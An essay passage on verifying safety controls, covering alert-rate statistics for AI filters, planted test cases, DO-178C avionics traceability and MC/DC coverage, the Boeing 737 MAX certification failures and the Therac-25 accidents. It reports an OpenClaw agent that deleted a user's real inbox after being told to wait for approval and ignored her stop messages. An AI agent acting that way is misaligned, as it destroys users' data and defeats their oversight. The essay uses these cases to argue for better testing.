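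Safety checks written in code can fail too. The smart-home skill had its confirmation step in code, and the door still opened. Software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, sometimes skipped a safety check. A check in code has to cover every route to the dangerous action, and someone has to confirm that it runs. Both are still much easier to test than whether a language model will always interpret a sentence as its author intended.

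### When a control has raised no alerts

Suppose a company adds a filter to its chatbot and sees no alerts in the first 10,000 requests. Perhaps nobody has made the kind of request that the filter is meant to catch, or perhaps the filter isn't working. If the company expects 1 request in 1,000 to trigger it, the chance of seeing no alerts from a working filter is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$$

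or about 0.005%. The formula is the same as for random checks of training episodes, except that here the absence of a finding is the warning sign. The check costs almost nothing, because the company only has to count alerts and compare the total with what it expected.

The result depends heavily on the expected rate. Suppose the engineers initially gave a 5% chance that the filter was dead, a 5% chance that such requests were a hundred times rarer than they thought, and a 90% chance that all was well. After 10,000 requests without an alert, they can practically rule out that all is well. But the chance that the filter is dead is only about 52%, and the chance that the requests are rarer than expected is about 48%, so they can't tell whether to repair the filter or correct the estimate.

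This check also takes a long time when the danger is rare. The table shows how many requests it takes before a working control would have less than a 5% chance of never having triggered, and how long a service with 10,000 requests a day would take to receive that many.

| Share of requests that should trigger the control | Requests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 7 hours |
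| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 8 years |

The requests that matter most, such as serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, are probably in the last row or beyond it. If the control never takes effect, the company could also learn this from the resulting harm.

Partial failures are even harder to spot. A filter that catches only half of what it should would raise about 5 alerts in 10,000 requests instead of 10, but a fully working filter has roughly a 7% chance of raising 5 or fewer. Changes in the count are also ambiguous. When Anthropic's August update cut Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, an outsider could not have told from that number whether the filter had become more precise or weaker.

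### Planted test cases

A better approach is to send the system requests that should trigger the control and see whether they do. For the Coda skill, a tester could create a worthless document in a test account, ask the agent to delete it, and check that the agent asks for confirmation before doing so. The tester would then refuse and check that the document is still there. The refusal is worth testing separately because the agent in the email case asked for approval and then ignored the answer.

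The engineers know the right answer to each planted case in advance and don't have to estimate how often real users make such requests. They can run the tests before launch and repeat them whenever the model, the system prompt or the skill changes. If a control fails on more than 5% of requests of a certain kind, the chance that it handles all 59 independent planted ones correctly is less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 5%. If 1 in 1,000 real requests is of that kind, the company would need around 59,000 real requests to encounter 59 of them, and it wouldn't know which ones they were.

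Planted cases are useful only to the extent that they resemble real use. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence team, learned this with her OpenClaw agent in February 2026. According to Goldman (2026), the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. It deleted her inbox and kept going despite her messages to stop, until she ran to the computer.

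Willison (2026) quotes her explanation that the real inbox was large enough to trigger *compaction*, in which the agent condenses earlier parts of a long conversation to save space. The agent lost her instruction to wait in the process. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A single test with a very large inbox might have exposed the fault, which a hundred more tests on the small one would probably have missed.

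Developers also need to know whether their tests would detect a broken control. *Structural coverage*, which avionics engineers use to measure how much of the code their tests run, can show that a test reached the control but not that it would have detected a failure. Developers can check this directly by switching off the control in a copy of the system and running the tests again. If the tests still pass, they don't detect the control's failure.

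Chip designers use planted faults in this way, and the method has become more useful now that language models write some of their checks. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026) had GPT-5.4 write checks for seven chip designs. They made 20 small changes to each design per round and counted how many the checks caught. When the checks caught fewer than 85% of the meaningful changes, the researchers gave the missed ones to the model so that it could write stronger checks.

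The checks eventually caught between 90% and 100% of the changes in six of the seven designs. In the seventh, a memory controller, they caught only 36.8% after four rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing changes whose effects did not appear within the number of steps the checker explored. The checks for that design may therefore be sound, but the planted faults can't confirm this, so an engineer would have to examine the missed changes one by one or run the checker for longer.

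## How certified avionics software ties requirements to code and tests

Unlike chip designers, who can decide for themselves how thoroughly to test their checks, companies that make avionics, the electronic systems on board aircraft, have to satisfy a regulator. The regulator expects records that link each software requirement to code, tests and results. Most of these companies follow DO-178C, a standard that the US aviation body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued the same text as ED-12C a month later.

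The standard is technically voluntary. The US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it an acceptable way to get software approved, but not the only one. A company that chooses this method must follow it in full. The European regulator, EASA, keeps its own guidance, *AMC 20-115D*, as close to the American text as it can.

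### Five levels

Before a company develops the software, engineers assess what could happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how many objectives the company has to meet. An objective is a result that the company must support with evidence, for example that its tests cover every high-level requirement. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a company that sells testing tools, gives these totals:

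| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the company tests the software against its high-level requirements but doesn't have to submit detailed requirements or source code as evidence. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) explains that this makes it easier to use components from suppliers who keep their code secret. At Level C, the company also has to test the software against its detailed requirements and show that its tests run every statement in the code.

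Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but one of them requires a demanding measure of test coverage. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey found this measure difficult and exorbitantly expensive. At the higher levels, people who didn't produce the work also have to do more of the checking.

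### From a requirement to a test result and back

In an invented example, one system requirement is that an aircraft's weather radar must not transmit on the ground, because it could harm people standing close to it. A *high-level requirement* describes what the software has to do, as seen from outside. Here, it must switch the radar off when the left and right main wheels both carry weight, or when the pilot selects standby. *Low-level requirements* add enough detail for a programmer to write the code, such as which signals to read and how often. A compiler then translates this source code into the machine code that runs on the aircraft.

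Engineers write the tests from the same requirements. A test case gives the inputs and the expected result, and a test procedure gives the steps for running it. DO-178C requires a link at every stage. According to Pothon, links between requirements and test cases help reviewers find untested requirements, links between test cases and procedures help them find cases without a procedure, and links between procedures and results help them find procedures that nobody ran.

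The links have to work in both directions, but DO-178C doesn't prescribe a format. NASA's *SWE-052*, a page in the agency's handbook for its own software, recommends a table that engineers fill in from left to right as the work proceeds. An engineer can start at a requirement and find its code, or start at a piece of code and find the reason for it. Gaps in the table point to different problems:

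| Gap | Likely problem | In the radar example |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement with no code | A missing function | Nobody programmed the standby setting |
| A requirement with no test | An untested claim | The standby setting exists, but no test selects it |
| Code with no requirement | An unrequested function, or a requirement that nobody wrote down | The radar also switches off at low speed |
| A test with no requirement | An unnecessary test, or a requirement that nobody wrote down | A test expects a warning light that no document mentions |

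Software sometimes needs code that no system requirement calls for. For example, a programmer might make the software ignore any wheel signal shorter than half a second, because a hard bump can briefly lift a wheel. DO-178C calls a rule like this a *derived requirement*. The developers have to write it down, give a reason for it and send it to the people assessing the whole aircraft's safety, who may know why half a second matters.

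A complete table can still contain wrong links. George Romanski, who served on the committee behind DO-178C and runs a certification company, discusses this in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014). One high-level requirement may lead to several low-level ones, and one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. Auditors often asked his company to explain these connections. The company now gives every link an identifier, a version and a review status, and explains in writing any connection that isn't obvious.

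NASA also requires its projects to link software requirements to hazards and known defects. If a test of the standby setting fails, these links let an engineer see at once that the fault may endanger people near the aircraft.

### Four tests for three inputs

A link shows that a requirement has a test, but the test may be a poor one. At Level A, engineers therefore use *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). For every true-or-false expression in the code, the tests must show that each input can change the outcome independently of the others.

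In the radar example, let $A$ mean that the left wheels carry weight, $B$ that the right wheels do, and $C$ that the pilot has selected standby:

$$\text{radar off} = (A \land B) \lor C$$

Here $\land$ means "and", and $\lor$ means "or". Four tests are enough:

| Test | A: weight on left wheels | B: weight on right wheels | C: standby | Radar off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
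| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in $A$, and the result changes, so $A$ matters. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for $B$, and tests 3 and 4 for $C$.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains why weaker measures miss errors. It covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but the same three measures remain in use. *Statement coverage*, the minimum at Level C, requires only that the tests run every statement. If the code consists of one instruction that runs when the condition is true, test 1 is enough. *Decision coverage*, which Level B adds, requires the whole expression to come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this, but they would still pass if the programmer had forgotten the standby setting, a mistake that test 4 would catch.

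Testing every combination would be safer still, and with three inputs it takes only eight tests. But an expression with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least $n+1$ tests. The tutorial gives figures for the Level A software in five pieces of airborne equipment from 1995. About 81% of the 20,256 logical expressions had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or 22 years at 100 tests a second, while MC/DC would need at least 37 tests.

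The smaller number of tests comes at a price. Suppose the programmer puts the brackets in the wrong place:

$$\text{radar off} = A \land (B \lor C)$$

All four tests still pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the standby setting now works only when the left wheels carry weight, so a pilot couldn't use it in flight. A fifth test that selects standby in the air would catch the error. An engineer who thought about how pilots use the radar would probably include it, but MC/DC doesn't require it.

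Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong numerical limit. If the software must act at altitudes above 2,500, tests at 25 and 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but they would pass even if the code used almost any other limit between those two values. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501.

### Code that no test runs

Structural coverage also helps engineers find code that shouldn't be there. They test the software against its requirements and record which code the tests run. If some code never runs, either the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the code is dead or deactivated.

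To fill the gap, the engineers have to return to the requirements and work out what the code should do. They may not write a test by reading the code, because such a test treats whatever the code does as correct and can't reveal that the programmer forgot to write a function. Romanski told Electronic Design that tools which generate tests from code risk "testing what the code does rather than checking what it's supposed to do".

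Returning to the requirements can expose an error even when every test has passed. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the software had to check that $A$ was true and that exactly one of $B$ and $C$ was true, but the programmer typed $B$ instead of $A$. Four tests, which reviewers had accepted as adequate, all gave the expected answers. But the coverage analysis showed that they had not fully exercised the expression. An engineer who went back to the requirement to write the missing test should notice the wrong letter. With the correct code, the same four tests would have achieved full coverage.

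*Dead code* is in the program by mistake and can't run. Suppose an early version of the radar software switched the radar off at low speed. The designers dropped that requirement, but the programmer left in the function, which nothing calls anymore. It does no harm today, but a later change could call it by accident. DO-178C added a broader term, *extraneous code*, for any code that is there because of an error, whether or not it can run. The company normally has to remove extraneous code. It may leave such code in the source files only if it shows that the code doesn't reach the finished program and has procedures to keep it out of future releases.

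*Deactivated code* is included on purpose and traces to a requirement. A manufacturer might install the same program on two aircraft models and switch off one function on the smaller model. An ISO/IEC working group on programming languages also lists diagnostic code and unused parts of a library as examples. The company has to identify this code during planning, and it has to design a mechanism that prevents accidental activation. It generally has to develop the code as carefully as the rest, though Pothon notes that DO-178C allows less rigour if no configuration will ever use the code.

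The same unused function could therefore be dead in one project and deactivated in another. Engineers can tell which only if somebody kept the links to the requirements up to date.

The aircraft runs machine code that a compiler produces from the source code, and the compiler may add instructions of its own. Tests that run every statement in the source may run 75% or less of the machine code, according to an estimate that Hayhurst and colleagues cite. At Level A, the company has to verify any added code that it can't trace directly to the source. Many coverage tools also insert instructions to record what runs, which changes the program under test, so engineers usually run the same tests on the altered and unaltered versions and compare the results. Romanski's company goes further and tests functions inside the complete program that will fly.

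### When the software changes

Avionics companies also update their software, and they have to know which version they are starting from. Their configuration records identify every source file and its version. Even at Level D, they have to archive enough to rebuild and retest the software later.

The FAA also has rules for software that technicians load onto equipment already on the aircraft. The equipment needs protection against corrupted or incomplete files and against accidental loading in flight. Technicians must also be able to verify the part number of what they have loaded, which identifies the version on the aircraft. ChatGPT's users have no equivalent way to check which snapshot of the model they are using.

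A company that wants to reuse or modify approved software also has to review the software's service history and its open *problem reports*, which record unresolved faults. It has to plan how to resolve any faults that could affect safety in the new installation, and correct related weaknesses in the development process before it goes ahead. Redwood Research wanted much the same from Anthropic after the first error that exposed a model's reasoning to the reward code.

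Engineers next do a *change impact analysis* to work out which requirements, hazards and tests a change affects before they release it. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) recommends starting with the approved version and listing the faults to correct and the functions to add. Engineers then consider the requirements, code, tools, processor, configuration data and connections to other systems. They have to include unedited parts that the change may affect. A new compiler version can also need analysis, even if the source code stays the same.

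Suppose an airline wants the radar to switch off whenever a maintenance panel is open. The engineers add a fourth input, $D$:

$$\text{radar off} = (A \land B) \lor C \lor D$$

The engineers follow the links from the high-level requirement to the low-level requirements, the code and the four tests. They run those tests again with the panel closed. The panel is a fourth input, and four inputs need at least five tests, so they add one that repeats test 3 with the panel open. They also check the cockpit display. Its code hasn't changed, but pilots may now see that the radar is off when they haven't selected standby. The safety engineers also have to consider the new hazard that a faulty panel sensor could switch off the radar in a storm.

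At the higher levels, someone other than the author must check much of this work. Quality-assurance staff separately check that the team followed its approved plans. The company then gives the FAA a summary of the impact analysis, and the FAA can ask to see the underlying records.

Avionics programs often read settings from a separate file. DO-178C allows a company to change and verify that file without testing the whole program again, provided it has already shown that the program handles every permitted value and copes with an invalid file. The company can also agree with the regulator in advance that airlines may modify certain parts of the software within set limits. The regulator then doesn't review each change within those limits. Both options require more work before the first approval but make later changes faster.

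### When the requirement is wrong

The radar requirement has a flaw that these checks could all miss. Pilots may want to look for storms just before take-off, while the aircraft's weight is still on its wheels. Even if every link were complete and every test passed, the crew would take off without seeing the weather ahead.

DO-178C largely leaves errors in the system requirements to the people who decide what the aircraft needs. The software team checks its high-level requirements against the system requirements and may notice a contradiction or something it can't test. But if a system requirement is clear and consistent yet wrong, the team will probably implement it as written.

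Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, set out the reasoning that DO-178C implies but doesn't spell out. They observe that it relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If the people running that process miss a danger, the software may have no requirement to prevent it. If they underestimate a danger, the software may get a lower level and less testing than it needs. (On the Boeing 737 MAX, the safety assessment was out of date.)

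This weakness has had practical consequences. In workshop slides, the computer scientist John Rushby (2016) attributed several failures to faults in the software's requirements rather than in its implementation.

### Whether the evidence predicts safety

Rapita's table gives a maximum rate of one in a billion for catastrophic failures, which regulators count per flight hour. Testing can't demonstrate a rate that low. By the same arithmetic as for an AI filter that raises no alerts, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine, to be 95% confident of meeting the target.

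DO-178C therefore relies on evidence about how the company specified, built and checked the software. Careful work plausibly leads to fewer dangerous faults, but nobody has a formula for converting 71 completed objectives into a failure rate. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that no one had yet defined objective test measures of software quality, and that the usual statistical methods for physical devices don't work for software.

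The standard's supporters can point out that companies and regulators have used it or its predecessor since 1992. According to Pothon, the people who planned DO-178C thought the older edition struck a good balance between effort and confidence, so they wanted to update it without making it harder to satisfy.

Rushby accepted that the older edition had worked, but added, "We don't really know why". That makes it hard to predict what will happen as conditions change, for example when aircraft become more autonomous. He also noted that updating the standard had taken a decade.

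His objection is strong. Aircraft also have backup systems, trained pilots and experienced engineers, and investigators study their accidents closely. A good safety record doesn't show how much any one of these contributed, let alone how much a single practice such as MC/DC did. Pothon remarks that people have discussed the definition of MC/DC much more than how well it helps engineers find errors, which is troubling because many developers consider it exorbitantly expensive.

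One alternative is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Holloway (2015), in *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain*, warned of "grave dangers" in emphasising evidence over argument. A company may have thousands of test results without explaining why they show that the aircraft is safe. Holloway and Graydon found it hard to tell how DO-178C's evidence supports its conclusions, and thought an approach based on explicit arguments seemed feasible.

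A safety case can make a persuasive argument that is wrong, and a regulator may find it harder to judge an argument than to check whether a company has met an objective. Rushby noted that the rail and nuclear industries and makers of infusion pumps already use safety cases, but he thought the method needed a scientific basis.

The case for DO-178C's methods is clearer if the aim is only to keep documents and software in step. An engineer can find and correct a requirement with no test, or code with no requirement, without knowing how much this lowers the risk of a crash.

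## The Boeing 737 MAX: an outdated safety assessment and an alert that did not work

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. Investigators found that the aircraft differed from its documents in two ways. Boeing had made an automatic flight control function more powerful without updating all of the safety assessments, and a cockpit alert that it described as standard did not work on most of the fleet.

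### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

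According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds and in conditions that airliners don't normally meet. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

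MCAS could also activate repeatedly, so two full activations could total 5 degrees if the pilots didn't counter the first. Indonesian accident investigators found in a simulator that the control column became "too heavy" to move after two such activations.

Two senior managers approved the new design on March 30. One of them, chief project engineer Michael Teal, later told the committee's staff that he hadn't known at the time that MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

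### Which documents recorded the change

Boeing did write down the new limit, but in an internal document that the FAA apparently never received. The table combines findings from the House committee and the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Review was a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions.

| Document | What it recorded about MCAS | Main readers |
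|---|---|---|
| Boeing's requirements sheet, July 2015 | Limit of 0.6 degrees | Boeing's engineers |
| The same sheet, March 30, 2016 | Limit of 2.5 degrees | Boeing's engineers |
| Certification plans and preliminary safety assessment | Nothing about the extension to low speeds | The FAA |
| Later safety and hazard assessments | Some changes but not others | Boeing and the FAA |
| Flight crew manual | No description, after Boeing asked to remove it | Pilots |

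Boeing says it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff saw the new version during test flights. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But Boeing had given the information in fragments to groups that had little contact with each other, and the FAA's technical staff would not have learned the sensor inputs or the limits of MCAS's authority from the certification documents.

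Hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the manual, on the grounds that it operated only far outside normal flight. The official, who did not know of the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner himself knew of it.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting it as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA approved the plan. Democratic staff wrote the House report, which is harshly critical of Boeing, but the international panel, which included the FAA's own specialists, reached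 similar conclusions about the documents.

### Four seconds or ten

The hazard assessment depended most on how quickly Boeing assumed pilots would react if MCAS activated by mistake. In simulator tests in 2012, one Boeing pilot stopped the runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing rated the failure one level lower, as hazardous, because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and work well together.

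That assumption affected the design. Boeing's assessment did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. A catastrophic rating would have made relying on one sensor very hard to justify, because FAA guidance says that no single component's failure should be able to cause a catastrophe.

Boeing kept almost the same account of these tests in six editions of the requirements sheet from 2015 to 2018. The tests covered only high-speed turns, the kind of manoeuvre Boeing had first designed MCAS for. After March 2016, the sheet listed the new limit alongside evidence about pilots' reactions that was more than three years older.

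No one had properly checked the four-second assumption. Boeing followed FAA guidance on how fast pilots respond to a runaway stabiliser, and the FAA then accepted assessments that depended on that figure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the guidance. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all the other alerts that a faulty sensor sets off. In both accidents, and on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

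In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who also did certification work for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another engineer wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor data were faulty. Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that no redesign was needed, partly because MCAS was "small in comparison" with other effects of a sensor failure.

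Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that its engineers had judged that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation. Their reasons were in an email summarising the June 2016 meeting, not in the formal certification records. An engineer who checked those records before making a change would not have found the judgement or been able to question it.

### Why nobody updated the assessments

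The safety assessment, which was meant to control risk, was out of date. Engineers had not traced the design to the hazards it could create, a level above the software. A change impact analysis should have traced how raising the limit on MCAS's stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees affected the hazard rating, the choice of one sensor, the crew manual and the pilots' training.

Boeing split the certification documents for MCAS between two plans, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash also found poor traceability in Boeing's revisions to the MCAS documents.

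The rules for modified aircraft also left a gap. They required Boeing to examine each change and the areas it affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so they seemed to need no new attention, even though their readings affected MCAS. The panel recommended that certification also cover "areas affecting a change", which would have included these sensors.

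The FAA also did not provide a strong independent check. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept responsibility for approving two important safety analyses related to MCAS, but delegated both approvals to Boeing in the last few months before certification.

Checking the code against its detailed requirements would probably not have exposed the problem, because the dangerous behaviour was part of the design. Boeing also had a broader requirement that MCAS "shall not interfere with dive recovery". But its tests did not combine a false sensor reading with all the resulting alerts, so this requirement provided almost no protection.

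### An alert that needed an optional display

The second failure was in the software, which was supposed to warn pilots when the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on the previous 737 since 2006, and Boeing had told airlines that it was standard on the MAX too, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). Airlines could also buy an indicator that displayed the angle, but fewer than one in five of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had one.

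Rockwell Collins, a supplier, wrote the display software. In January 2014 a joint review with Boeing produced a requirement that tied the alert to the optional indicator. In June Collins noticed that the written requirements didn't say whether to connect the two, and asked Boeing to clarify. In November Boeing decided that the alert should work independently of the indicator, and it did in the versions that Collins delivered in early 2015.

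A fix for a different problem then broke the alert. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear together with a flag marking the sensor data as invalid. Collins fixed this in July by making the software show the alert only if the indicator was on the display. Boeing retested the flag, found the problem resolved and accepted the software.

Let $D$ mean that the sensors disagree for long enough, and $I$ that the aircraft has the optional indicator. The requirement and the delivered software were then

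$$\text{required: alert} = D \qquad\qquad \text{delivered: alert} = D \land I$$

They give different results only when $D$ is true and $I$ is false, so engineers could detect the error only by simulating disagreeing sensors on an aircraft without the indicator. Either Boeing's retest omitted that case or nobody noticed the result.

The alert was a control that had not been implemented on more than 80% of the fleet. Following the link from the requirement to its tests should have exposed the fault, because a change to the alert's logic was a reason to rerun those tests with and without the indicator. Full MC/DC on the new expression would also have required testing the missing case, although a test written from the new code would still have passed.

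### What Boeing did after finding the error

Boeing discovered the problem during tests in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe. Boeing decided to delay the fix until a software update planned for 2020, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

By then engineers knew that the software didn't meet the requirement. They had filed a problem report, and Boeing recorded the delay in a certification document, but it did not correct the manual or warn its customers. One employee wrote in October that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". Boeing prepared a less formal notice for airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described a working alert. By the time of the crash that October, Boeing had delivered about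 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

Boeing told the FAA about the error only after the crash, more than 14 months after finding it. The House committee dates this disclosure before Boeing's November 6 bulletin to pilots, while AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) dates it afterwards. In the bulletin, Boeing mentioned that the alert depended on the optional indicator but did not present this as a fault.

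The following spring, Boeing explained publicly in its *737 MAX Updates* (2019) that the alert "was not activated as intended". Its May 5 statement, reproduced by ASDNews (2019), added that the software "delivered to Boeing" had linked the alert to the indicator. This was true, but Boeing had tested and accepted that software. The FAA later told Congress that its safety rules had not required the alert, but that the alert had to work on every MAX once it was part of the approved design.

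### What caused the crashes

In both accidents, a false reading from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. In its later review, the FAA listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's trim authority as safety issues. All three were design faults, and the aircraft would have been just as dangerous if every document had described them accurately.

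Better documents would have given people more chances to object. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that a fully informed FAA would probably have demanded a special paper on MCAS, and that this paper would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement in hindsight. The missing description in the pilots' manual was more directly connected to the accidents, since the Indonesian investigators thought that a crew who didn't know about MCAS could mistake it for the ordinary speed trim system.

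The broken alert probably mattered less than the outdated safety assessment. The sensor fitted to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash was wrong by 21 degrees, so a working alert should have appeared on the next flight and might have led mechanics to the sensor before the fatal one. But the crew on that earlier flight already had three other alerts and a shaking control column, and the captain didn't tell maintenance staff about the shaking. The alert also wouldn't have stopped MCAS or shown pilots how to stop it. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA each concluded that the lack of a working alert did not make the aircraft unsafe.

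### What changed afterwards

The most direct reforms were to the aircraft. In November 2020, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered new flight control software, new display software and revised crew procedures. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the changes were meant to prevent MCAS from activating by mistake and to make the alert work. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and agreed to describe it in the manuals. Because of the error in the alert, it also changed how it verifies software.

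The Joint Authorities Technical Review had also recommended that manufacturers assess each modification at the level of the whole aircraft, and that the FAA add steps to bring later design changes back into the safety assessments. It also called for safety engineers independent of the design team, and for Boeing's FAA representatives to be able to raise concerns without pressure from the company. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that act on the flight controls without a pilot's command.

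It is much harder to tell whether the certification reforms work. The panel put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash every 2.5 to 3 million flights. By the same arithmetic as for a filter that raises no alerts, the MAX would need at least 7.5 million flights without a fatal crash for 95% confidence that it was safer than that average. Even then, the record wouldn't separate the effect of better certification from that of a second sensor. More useful measures would be how often FAA reviewers find a safety assessment that doesn't match the current design, and how long the manufacturer takes to correct it.

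## Medical device software: Therac-25 and the tracing of hazards to working controls

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left software errors out of its first hazard analysis of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that relied on software to keep patients safe. This was a more basic mistake than Boeing's failure to keep its hazard analysis of MCAS up to date. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and from the files of US and Canadian regulators.

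### A fault that the hardware had hidden

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing a far stronger electron beam at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each kind of treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the beam could reach the patient at a dangerous concentration.

AECL's earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with *interlocks*, devices that physically stop the beam from starting in an unsafe state. On the Therac-25, AECL assigned much of that work to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. One programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an even older machine's code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know about the borrowed routines.

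The Therac-20's good record made its code look safer than it was. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 used for teaching blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After the Therac-25 accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to a software bug that students triggered by editing the treatment settings in unusual ways. When this happened, the protective circuits kept the beam off.

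A bug in the Therac-25's software gave two patients fatal radiation overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in spring 1986. In each case the operator had typed "x" for X-ray by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. One part of the software detected the correction and moved the turntable, but another part had already finished reading the settings, so it left the beam set for X-rays.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the software in it. Years of safe use are therefore good evidence that reused code will be safe in a new system only if that system has the same protections as the old one.

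### The 1983 hazard analysis

In March 1983 AECL drew up a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from a harmful event and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and left any remaining ones out of the analysis.

The tree did contain a box labelled "Computer selects wrong energy", with a probability of $10^{-11}$, and another for selecting the wrong mode, with a probability of $4 \times 10^{-9}$. AECL justified neither number. The tree's assumptions suggest that both covered only hardware faults in the computer. So AECL had listed the right hazard but left out its most likely cause, software errors, and a reader who checked only the list of hazards would have missed the omission.

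AECL's testing could not have supported such numbers. The quality assurance manager told hospitals that the software had 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would give 95% confidence only that failures happened less often than about once every 900 hours.

### A repair for the wrong fault

In July 1985 a Therac-25 in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the P key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and tried four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

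AECL couldn't reproduce the fault, but suspected one of the switches that signalled the turntable's position to the computer. It changed the design so that a single faulty switch couldn't give the computer a wrong position. It then told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved "by at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000 times. Yet in its report to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), it wrote that it could not be firm on the cause of the accident.

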